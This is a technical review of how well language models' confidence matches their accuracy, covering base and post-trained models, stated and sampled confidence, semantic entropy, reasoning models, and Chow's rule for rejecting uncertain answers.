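Later work has mostly strengthened the doubt. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had the open models Qwen and Llama predict, from the question alone, whether each of them would answer MMLU questions correctly. Each was about as good at predicting the other's correctness as its own. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear predictor of correctness to a model's internal activity just after it had processed a trivia question. The predictor also worked on other knowledge datasets and did better than asking the model for its confidence. That supports the idea that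 the information is there before the model writes anything, but the predictor could be detecting only how hard the questions are in general.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) explains why the question is hard to settle. Different models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's internal activity can stand in for another's, which would hide any private information a model had. The remedy is to test on questions where the models disagree, as Anthropic had done with models A and B. The paper also warns that a model's own activity can be the best predictor of its successes without showing self-knowledge. In some comparisons where this happened, the model was also better at predicting other models' successes, which points to a stronger model.

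"Know what they know" is too strong for P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, which is probably mostly a good estimate of the question's difficulty. The multiple-choice results support the claim better, for base models given lettered options and preferably some examples. In a brief experiment in the same paper, models trained with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues, who hoped the work would help in training more honest models, also note that pretraining imitates human writing and that their tests don't separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

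## What did post-training do to calibration?

The well-calibrated language models of 2022 were base models, but most people use assistants. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* briefly tests how post-training affects calibration. The researchers trained their base models with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and the resulting models' calibration curves looked very poor on three test sets. Dividing the logits by a single temperature of 2.5 on all three test sets removed most of the miscalibration.

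A temperature of 2.5 is a strong correction, higher than any that Clarté and colleagues needed for their image networks. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.92, dividing its logits by 2.5 lowers that probability to 0.73.

The result did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. In earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF models had also scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. The researchers cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

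### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which plots the model's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. OpenAI grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave to each letter, then plotted the share of right answers in each group. OpenAI describes the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

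Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable on one test, but it didn't make the model worse at answering questions. The base model and the RLHF model scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. On another test, TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, the RLHF model did much better, although OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained any of the test questions.

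OpenAI did not disclose its training method, except to say that it used RLHF, so the plots can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration.

### Why a reward sharpens the probabilities

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and for questions of this kind A is right 60% of the time. If a model gives A a probability of p, its expected log loss is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p).

Now suppose the developer instead lets the model pick an answer, choosing A with probability p, and gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

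0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

| Probability of A | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.560 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.600 |

If A is the right answer 60% of the time, log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. The expected reward for correct answers, however, keeps rising until the model picks A every time, because B is less likely to be right. Training on this reward alone would therefore push the probability of A to 1.

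Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. If r(x) is the average reward for answer x and β is the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are

new p(x) ∝ old p(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

With a penalty weight of β = 1/3, a calibrated probability of 0.60 becomes 0.73, and 0.90 becomes 0.99. Dividing the new logits by 2.5 gives 0.60 and 0.86, so in this simple case a single temperature corrects most of the miscalibration. A weaker penalty makes the probabilities more extreme, and with β = 0.05 the 0.60 becomes 0.99.

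In RLHF, unlike in this example, the reward comes from a model of human preferences, not an answer key. If people prefer a wrong answer because it sounds better, training can raise its probability above the right one's. Temperature scaling can't correct that because it never changes which answer is most probable.

### Is the probability still an estimate?

One objection to the GPT-4 plots is that they show how often the model gives an answer, not how likely that answer is to be correct given the model's information. A quiz contestant who thinks A is 60% likely to be correct should answer A every time, but that doesn't mean the contestant is 100% confident. A post-trained model's probability may likewise not measure its confidence, because training rewards the model for its choice of answer, and the probability only determines how often it makes that choice.

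The temperature result supports this objection. If RLHF had given the 60% questions and the 90% questions the same probability, no temperature could have separated them. Since one temperature largely repaired the curves, much of the information about which answers were more certain was still in the logits. But this doesn't show that the model holds an accurate estimate somewhere else. The two GPT-4 plots don't include a temperature correction, so they don't show whether GPT-4's logits also kept this information. Even if they did, the uncorrected probabilities would still mislead anyone who reads them as the chance that an answer is correct.

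### Supervised tuning and RLHF

Post-training often starts with supervised tuning, also called instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers with the same log loss as in pretraining. RLHF or a similar method follows. The Anthropic and OpenAI comparisons covered the whole process, but Zhu and colleagues measured the two stages separately on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-weight base model from Meta.

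They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. For supervised tuning, they compared two datasets cut to the same size. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. OpenAssistant consists of conversations that volunteers wrote.

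Supervised tuning generally worsened calibration, and tuning on Alpaca did more harm than tuning on OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues compared the meanings of the answers in each dataset and found Alpaca's more alike, which they suggest explains the difference. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass through the data, perhaps because it had learned to follow the instructions, but its calibration worsened with further passes. Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they fine-tuned smaller models for longer.

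The harm was much smaller with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Additional passes with LoRA often changed the ECE by only about 0.1 points.

The researchers then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. The ECE did not get significantly worse, even after three passes. They concluded that supervised tuning harms calibration and that RLHF has little further effect.

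Zhu and colleagues' result is weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration. They used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computation, and they had found that LoRA limits the damage to calibration, so their RLHF may have changed the model too little to show an effect. They also started from a model whose calibration supervised tuning had already worsened, so the experiment doesn't show what RLHF would do to a well-calibrated model.

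### Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers at Apple came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models on open-ended questions, where token probabilities are hard to interpret because an answer can have many wordings. They measured confidence in four steps:

1. Put five solved examples in the prompt, followed by the question.
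2. Sample 50 answers from the model at a temperature of 1.
3. Group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". For most mathematics answers a simple program did this, and for the rest another language model did.
4. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 samples as the confidence.

If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 0.7.

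The study ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The questions covered trivia, obscure facts, school mathematics and competition-level mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a short phrase or a sentence. Size made no significant difference, and even models with fewer than a billion weights did well. Among Anthropic's base models, by contrast, larger ones had been better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

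Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To find out which stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

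All three versions share the same pretraining, so comparing them isolates the effect of post-training better than comparing unrelated models would. But the comparison covers only one lineage, and DPO came after supervised tuning, so it doesn't show what DPO would do alone.

### A loss that a simple adjustment could still lower

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference between the stages by extending Błasiok and colleagues' argument about classifiers, which is that a miscalibrated model could lower its log loss with a simple adjustment to its confidence, so good training should already have made that adjustment. A language model can't adjust its confidence in an answer such as "Paris" directly, because it has no single number for it. It must instead reduce the total probability of all the sentences that give that answer, starting with the first token. It therefore needs to encode, before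 it writes anything, how likely it is to give that answer, but it doesn't need to encode which answer is right.

The argument has three steps, and only one has a full proof:

- A model is perfectly calibrated by meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any way of grouping the answers.
- Pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, with partial support from theory.
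- The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers. The researchers prove a weaker version, which is that such a model could make the adjustment with a small addition to its computation. They don't prove that training would find it.

They tested the last idea on school mathematics problems with five base models from the Qwen2.5 family. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This is a correlation on one dataset, but it is a real test because the prediction doesn't use the correct answers.

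The argument also applies to supervised tuning, which minimises log loss too. It doesn't apply to RLHF or DPO, because neither minimises a proper score. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the argument therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but doesn't rule it out.

The argument could also explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Language model developers stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while classifier developers often watch the error rate instead and keep training even as the held-out loss gets worse, as Guo and colleagues did with their ResNet.

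Nakkiran and colleagues found that supervised tuning mostly preserved calibration in one lineage, while Zhu and colleagues found that it did most of the harm in another. They measured different things. Supervised tuning changes how a model phrases its text, which can distort the probability of the next token in a Wikipedia passage without changing how often the model's answers agree in meaning. The datasets and the amount of training also differed. Log loss on a small, repetitive dataset can produce overconfidence through overfitting, as it did in image classifiers. Training on a reward can produce it even with unlimited data, and both could happen in the same model.

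### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought reasoning disrupted the calibration of base models even without post-training. Models that were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately became underconfident on the same problems when they reasoned step by step first.

Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning would break calibration, because a model can't usually predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The underconfidence comes from how they define the model's answer, which is the most common one across many attempts. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, and the other 20 make different mistakes. The model's answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.6. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it.

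In this example, each of the 50 attempts has a 60% chance of being right, so 0.6 would be a fair confidence for a person who reads only one of them. That confidence is too low for the majority answer.

Reasoning also made the post-trained models miscalibrated on mathematics. They were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition-level ones.

### The Qwen3 comparison

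In May 2025, Tao, Dong and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* that post-training improves calibration. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. For Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, they compared base and post-trained versions at six sizes.

The researchers used a single prompt to ask each model for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to tell it to hedge its wording if it was unsure. They took three measures of confidence from each response: the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the number the model stated, and a separate language model's rating of how certain the wording sounded.

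The table gives the ECE before and after post-training.

| Size (billions of weights) | Token probabilities | Stated number | Hedging in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 54.6% → 57.9% | 71.1% → 66.3% | 32.1% → 35.6% |
| 1.7 | 43.5% → 53.9% | 53.9% → 49.9% | 33.4% → 33.7% |
| 4 | 32.4% → 41.8% | 40.3% → 37.0% | 32.9% → 32.8% |
| 8 | 31.0% → 36.3% | 35.9% → 32.0% | 30.7% → 29.9% |
| 14 | 27.0% → 29.2% | 33.5% → 26.6% | 28.4% → 24.7% |
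| 30 | 25.3% → 26.9% | 32.4% → 26.4% | 26.9% → 24.3% |

Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved the ECE of the stated number at every model size but worsened the ECE of the token probabilities at every size. The hedging results got worse for the two smallest models, barely changed at 4 billion weights and improved for the larger models. These results don't support their claim that post-training consistently improved both ECE and AUROC by all three methods. Tao and colleagues also say that their finding agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues, but Zhu and colleagues found that supervised tuning harmed calibration.

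The AUROC results are closer to the claim. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose at five of the six model sizes, and at 14 billion weights it went from 0.60 to 0.70. Post-training therefore made the token probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones but moved their values further from the true frequencies. This fits the objection that post-training distorts the scale of the probabilities more than it destroys the information in them.

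However, Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation, while OpenAI's GPT-4 plots used the probability of the answer letter alone. Suppose a response has 100 tokens. If the probability of the answer letter drops from 1 to 0.5, the average falls by only 0.005. The average therefore mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a post-trained model may score high on it because it writes in a regular style.

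Much of the improvement in the stated numbers may simply reflect higher accuracy. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, so the 14-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence was at most 93% before post-training and 90% after it. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 63.2%. If overconfidence accounts for all of the ECE, more than half of the improvement came from higher accuracy and the rest from slightly lower stated confidence, and the post-trained model was still overconfident by about 27 points.

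The comparison also gives base models an unusual task. The number a base model writes after "Confidence" depends on what tends to follow such words in its training data, while post-training teaches a model to follow the kind of instruction the test relies on. The researchers discarded responses that didn't follow the required format, about 17% on average across the models and up to 5,000 out of about 12,000 for the smallest Qwen3. Base models may have lost more responses than post-trained ones, which would leave the two versions with different sets of questions.

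They also sampled ten answers per question and took the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence, a measure similar to the one Nakkiran and colleagues used. The post-trained 14-billion-weight model had an ECE of 20.3% with this method, lower than with the other three. They didn't run this test on the base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training improved or worsened calibration.

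### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was far better calibrated than GPT-3.5. The researchers, from Microsoft and OpenAI, tested the models on medical questions, including official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. They had GPT-4 answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

Nori and colleagues used the text-only version of GPT-4 and describe GPT-4 as a model optimised for chat, so they were probably testing the post-trained model. Even so, their result is compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its own base model, while Nori and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.5. The post-trained GPT-4 can be worse calibrated than the base GPT-4 and still better calibrated than GPT-3.5.

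Accuracy probably explains part of the gap between generations. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 86.7% of one set of practice questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 53.6%. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, GPT-4 could have been overconfident by at most about 13 points on average on those questions, and GPT-3.5 by at most about 46.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses rewards that a program can check, such as by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. The example of the 60% question applies directly, since the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a checkable reward, training doesn't favor answers that only sound right, but the probabilities can still sharpen. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, there is no theoretical reason to expect calibration after training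 with this method, RLHF or DPO.

Post-trained Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning, and in tests they were better calibrated with it. For the 14-billion-parameter model, turning reasoning on cut the ECE of its stated confidence from 26.6% to 9.6% and that of its token probabilities from 29.2% to 9.0%. For the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 19.3% to 2.5%.

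Higher accuracy accounts for part of this. The 14-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.9%, which lowered the limit on its average overconfidence from 36.8 points to 17.1. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 72% of that limit to 56%. The largest model's ECE fell from 71% of its own limit to 21%, so reasoning seems to have improved its calibration by more than the gain in accuracy explains.

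Tao and colleagues discarded responses that ran out of space before giving an answer, which happened especially often with reasoning models. The questions that take the longest to reason through are probably among the hardest, so leaving them out may have made the models look more accurate and better calibrated than they are.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because both modes belong to the same post-trained model and differ in whether it reasons before answering. Measuring that effect would require testing one model just before and just after the training stage that used the reward, with the same questions and the same measure of confidence, as in the Mistral comparison.

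## How did researchers move from token probabilities to asking and sampling?

After post-training distorted the token probabilities of assistants such as GPT-4, researchers turned to other measures of confidence. Some used verbalized confidence, asking the model to state how sure it was. Others used sampling-based confidence, asking the model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agreed.

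Post-training was one reason for the change. Another was that token probabilities measure the chance of a particular wording, and one meaning has many wordings. As Lin, Hilton and Evans point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence in the vaccine, not in the wording of the sentence. Jiang and colleagues had added up the probabilities of a few rephrasings, but a complicated claim has too many to list. A false sentence can also be made of probable tokens. Xiong, Hu and colleagues give an example in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word fits the words around it.

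The third reason was that commercial services for models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often returned text without token probabilities, so outside researchers had only the text to work with.

### Matching a chatbot's wording to its accuracy

People read confidence from wording such as "Obviously" or "I'm not sure, but". In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) tested whether a chatbot's wording matched its accuracy. They asked trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion weights, trained on Reddit conversations. People then labeled each answer as right or wrong and its tone as confident or doubtful. BlenderBot got only about 5% of the questions right. It answered 28% in a confident tone, and 13.7% of those answers were right.

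The researchers then trained a small extra network that used BlenderBot's internal activity to predict the probability that an answer was right. They also fine-tuned BlenderBot to rewrite an answer in a confident or doubtful tone while keeping its content. If the predicted probability was above 0.375, BlenderBot answered confidently, and otherwise it hedged. With this system, 38.9% of the confident answers were right.

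Most of the improvement came from hedging nearly every answer. Out of 3,793 questions, the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72. The number of answers that were both confident and right fell from about 145 to 28, although overall accuracy hardly changed. A user who ignored hedged answers would therefore miss most of the right ones.

The extra network did almost as well when it saw only the question, with a log loss of 0.180 instead of 0.165. As with P(IK), it may have learned mainly which questions are hard. Tone was also hard to score. All three annotators agreed on the tone of only 44% of the answers, but they agreed on the correctness of 94%.

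### Training GPT-3 to state a percentage

Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 to state its confidence itself. They used arithmetic partly because GPT-3 is good and bad at different problems from people, so copying human expressions of confidence wouldn't help it. The training worked as follows:

1. GPT-3 answers 100 questions of one type, such as adding numbers of a certain length.
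2. The researchers calculate its accuracy on that type, say 61%.
3. They fine-tune GPT-3 to write "61%" as its confidence after each of those answers, right or wrong.

The labels are crude because an easy question gets low confidence if most questions of its type are hard. The training data covered mainly addition and subtraction. The researchers then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

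They compared the stated percentages with the probability of the answer's tokens and with a version of P(True) trained on the same arithmetic. They also tried giving every answer the same confidence. The table shows the Brier score, then the calibration error computed with bins that each hold the same number of answers.

| Confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
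| Stated percentage | 0.220, 16.4% | 0.155, 19.0% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374, 33.7% | 0.104, 9.4% |
| Trained probability of "True" | 0.337, 38.4% | 0.117, 7.1% |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341, 31.1% | 0.153, 8.5% |

Stated percentages were clearly best on the questions with several right answers. A model asked for a prime number may divide its probability among dozens of primes, so each has a low probability even though all are right. On multiplication and division, stated percentages were worse than both kinds of probability and no better than a constant. Elsewhere the paper gives Brier scores of 0.290 and 0.127 for stated confidence, which would beat the constant on both tests but still be worse than the two probabilities on multiplication and division.

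Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had only learned rules of thumb, such as lower confidence for longer numbers. On multiplication and division, a simple model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a Brier score of 0.177, much worse than the 0.127 for GPT-3's stated confidence. On questions with several right answers, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.297 and 0.290. The evidence that GPT-3 had learned more than such rules therefore comes mostly from the multiplication and division test.

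### Asking assistants directly

Assistants follow instructions, so researchers could ask them for a probability without further training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) began by comparing the base and assistant versions of Meta's open model Llama-2-70B. RLHF generally worsened the calibration of its log probabilities, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. They then tested five assistants on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions.

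Their most effective prompts asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers took the guess with the highest probability as the answer. The idea came from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Many of the services hid token probabilities, so for comparison the researchers sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one as the confidence. The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

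| Model and questions | Agreement among ten samples | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 14.0% → 9.7% | 5.4% → 5.7% |
| GPT-3.5, science | 25.6% → 18.0% | 6.5% → 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 45.1% → 31.7% | 20.3% → 18.9% |
| GPT-4, trivia | 7.8% → 6.7% | 4.1% → 3.9% |
| GPT-4, science | 21.9% → 16.5% | 5.6% → 5.9% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 44.5% → 33.4% | 19.8% → 14.4% |

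Asking for four guesses cut the ECE by more than half in five of six cases before temperature scaling, and in three of six when both methods used it. Tian and colleagues describe an ECE that averages squared gaps, so these figures are best compared only with each other. Much of the gain came from listing alternatives. When GPT-4 gave a single guess with a probability, its ECE on the science questions was 20.1%.

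Asking improved the scale of the confidences much more than their order. To measure the order, Tian and colleagues averaged a model's accuracy as they dropped more and more questions, starting with those where its confidence was lowest. Moving from sampling to asking changed GPT-4's score from 0.950 to 0.959 on trivia and from 0.820 to 0.815 on science. For Claude 1, an early Anthropic assistant, the score fell from 0.915 to 0.814 on trivia, so asking lost information that the samples contained. The researchers could not explain why some assistants were so much better at this than others.

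They also had the models choose from a list of phrases such as "Likely". They turned each phrase into a number, using either a survey of 123 people or the accuracy of earlier answers given with that phrase. With the second method, GPT-4's ECE on the science questions was 2.8%.

### The limits of asking

Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. They asked five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to state their confidence in their answers to eight sets of questions, including mathematics, law and business ethics. Most of the stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The researchers suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. Averaged over the eight sets, ECE was 52.0% for GPT-3 and 18.0% for GPT-4. AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3, about the same as chance, and only 0.63 for GPT-4.

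A low ECE could also be misleading. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE was only 6.4%, but the stated confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong.

Better prompts reduced the ECE but left AUROC close to chance, and no prompt was best in every case. For GPT-4, the most consistent improvement came from starting a new conversation and asking how likely the answer was to be right. This fits a finding, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, that assistants were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user supplied it.

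Xiong and colleagues' results differ from those of Tian and colleagues partly because the two studies used different questions. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall and warned that reasoning might be different. In both studies, listing alternatives improved calibration. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5's average ECE was 25.0% when it reasoned step by step and stated one confidence, and 17.8% when it gave several guesses.

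### Counting agreement among samples

The simplest way to estimate confidence from sampling, often called self-consistency, is to take the share of sampled answers that match the given answer. Xiong and colleagues took five samples per question from GPT-3.5, with step-by-step reasoning. On school mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.55 for stated confidence to 0.93 for agreement. Across five sets of questions, average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73, while average ECE fell from 25.0% to 18.7%. Results were still poor on professional law, with an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 26.0%. Asking the model once for several guesses gave about the same average ECE as sampling, 17.8%, but a lower AUROC of 0.65.

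Sampling beat asking in this study, but Tian and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The most likely reason is that the models made different kinds of mistakes in the two sets of tests. Arithmetic slips tend to vary from sample to sample, so the correct answer is the one that recurs. A model that has learned a popular misconception, however, can repeat it in every sample. This would explain why agreement among ten samples was so poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, with an ECE of about 45% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Post-training also affects sampling, because the samples come from the same sharpened probabilities.

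Measuring agreement also takes more computation, since five samples need about five times as much as one. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 samples and found that the gains shrank as the number grew. They also gave the model misleading hints, such as "I think the answer might be ...", and counted how often it kept its answer. This gave an average AUROC of 0.70, slightly below plain resampling.

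Combining stated confidence with sampling had mixed results. Weighting each of GPT-4's sampled answers by the confidence the model stated with it raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.84 on business ethics but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.41 on mathematics, and the average over six datasets stayed at 0.67. A different method, which used only the order of the model's guesses across samples, barely changed AUROC but cut the average ECE from 12.0% to 6.9%.

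### What entropy adds to agreement

Suppose a model answers "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympic Games?" ten times, and seven of the answers mean Paris. Grouping the answers by meaning gives an agreement of 0.7.

That number says nothing about the other three answers. They might all be Athens, or they might be Athens, London and St Louis. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), distinguishes the two cases. If p(c) is the probability of meaning c, then

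semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the meanings c.

| Ten answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Paris | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 Paris, 3 Athens | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7 Paris, 1 Athens, 1 London, 1 St Louis | 0.7 | 0.94 |

The entropy is higher when the remaining answers are more scattered. With ten different answers it would reach 2.30, the logarithm of 10.

Kuhn and colleagues grouped the answers with a smaller language model trained on natural language inference. Two answers count as the same if, given the question, each implies the other. On 300 hand-labelled answers, this method was right 92.7% of the time for trivia and 95.5% for questions about a conversation. They then added up the probabilities that the model that wrote the answers gave to the distinct answers in each group, which requires access to token probabilities. The table above instead uses each group's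 share of the samples, which works with any service that returns text.

They tested the measure on OPT, a family of models from Meta. On trivia questions, with the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy predicted whether an answer was correct better than ordinary entropy, the overlap in wording between answers, or P(True) did. Its lead grew with model size, and fewer than 20 samples were often enough. Because these were base models, the result doesn't show how well the method works after post-training.

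Semantic entropy is not a probability of being right, so a value of 0.61 can't be compared directly with accuracy. Getting calibrated confidence from it requires converting it using questions with known answers. It also describes the question rather than a particular answer. If the user sees the one sample that said London, the entropy is still 0.94, but the share of samples agreeing with London is 0.1.

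Semantic entropy can also miss a model's ignorance. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides a model's uncertainty about meaning into two parts. Semantic entropy is the part that remains when the model is assumed to be right. The other part is uncertainty about whether the model itself is right. Measuring it would require comparing many plausible versions of the model, which is very hard with billions of weights.

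### Where the signals disagree

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to produce that exact text |
| P(True) | How likely the model is to label a proposed answer as true |
| Stated number or phrase | What the model writes when someone asks for its confidence |
| Agreement among samples | How likely the model is to give an answer with the same meaning again |
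| Semantic entropy | How widely the model's answers spread over different meanings |

There is some evidence that models can state low confidence even when they give the same answer every time. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on trivia or science, even though their sampled answers agreed with one another far more often than they were correct. The lower confidence may have been a response to the style of trick questions rather than to uncertainty about the particular answer, and the stated confidences on TruthfulQA were still badly calibrated.

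In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used sampling to train models to state their confidence. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers agreed, and fine-tuned the model to state how often answers with that much agreement were right. After training, the model needs only one response per question to state its confidence.

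On school mathematics, the ECE of GPT-4.1-mini fell from 75% to 4% and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Before training, the model usually stated a confidence of about 0.9, so an ECE of 75% means it got at most a quarter of the problems right. Accuracy barely changed over the three sets of training questions, so the gain in AUROC came from the stated confidences. The improvement was smaller on medicine, law and TruthfulQA, which were not in the training data. Models trained to state a number didn't reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks gave broader gains.

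### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering. In the Qwen3 comparison, turning reasoning on improved the calibration of stated confidence by more than the gain in accuracy explained. Tao and colleagues also found that, on average across their 80 models, reasoning models had a clearly lower ECE and a slightly higher AUROC than the others. In the models examined most closely, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. With reasoning on, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights did as well as or better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, which answers without a long chain of steps.

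Across the 80 models, hedging in the wording was a better signal than the stated number or the token probabilities, by both ECE and AUROC. But the prompt told each model to hedge if it was unsure, so the wording may be less informative in ordinary conversation. A separate language model also rated the wording, and it gave high uncertainty to responses that ignored the instructions. Small models often ignored them when they were wrong, which made their hedging look more informative than it was.

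Tao and colleagues left sampling out of their main comparison because it takes more compute and measures uncertainty about the question more than confidence in a single response. Nakkiran and colleagues relied on sampling, and found that base models were no longer calibrated when they reasoned step by step. Reasoning can therefore improve the calibration of one confidence signal while worsening that of another.

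The models in the 80-model study date from May 2025 or earlier, and developers have published little about the calibration of newer ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had included such results.

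## When should a model decline to answer?

A developer can use any of these confidence signals to decide whether a model should answer a question. Researchers call this selective prediction, and the idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. A worn letter might be an "O" or a "Q", and the machine could guess or reject the character. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated this choice as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a penalty to each outcome, and the machine takes the action with the lowest expected penalty.

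### Chow's rule

Highleyman (1962), who credits Chow with the general solution, used a simple set of costs. A right answer costs nothing, a rejection costs c₀ and an error costs c, which is more than c₀. If the most probable answer has probability p, answering costs c(1 − p) on average and rejecting always costs c₀. The machine should therefore answer when

c(1 − p) < c₀, which means p > 1 − c₀/c.

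If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, the threshold on the top probability p is 0.9. At p = 0.95, the average penalty for answering is 0.5, so the machine should answer. At p = 0.8 it is 2, so the machine should reject. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. Chow also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate, which suits an office whose staff can check only a limited number of characters a day. The best rule is again a threshold on the top probability.

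*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that a machine's error rate can be calculated from its rejection rates at different confidence thresholds. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 makes a character-recognition machine reject another 2% of all characters. It would have misread about 19.5% of those, so the error rate falls by about 0.4 percentage points. Adding up such steps from the current threshold to 1 gives the whole error rate, without anyone checking which characters the machine misread.

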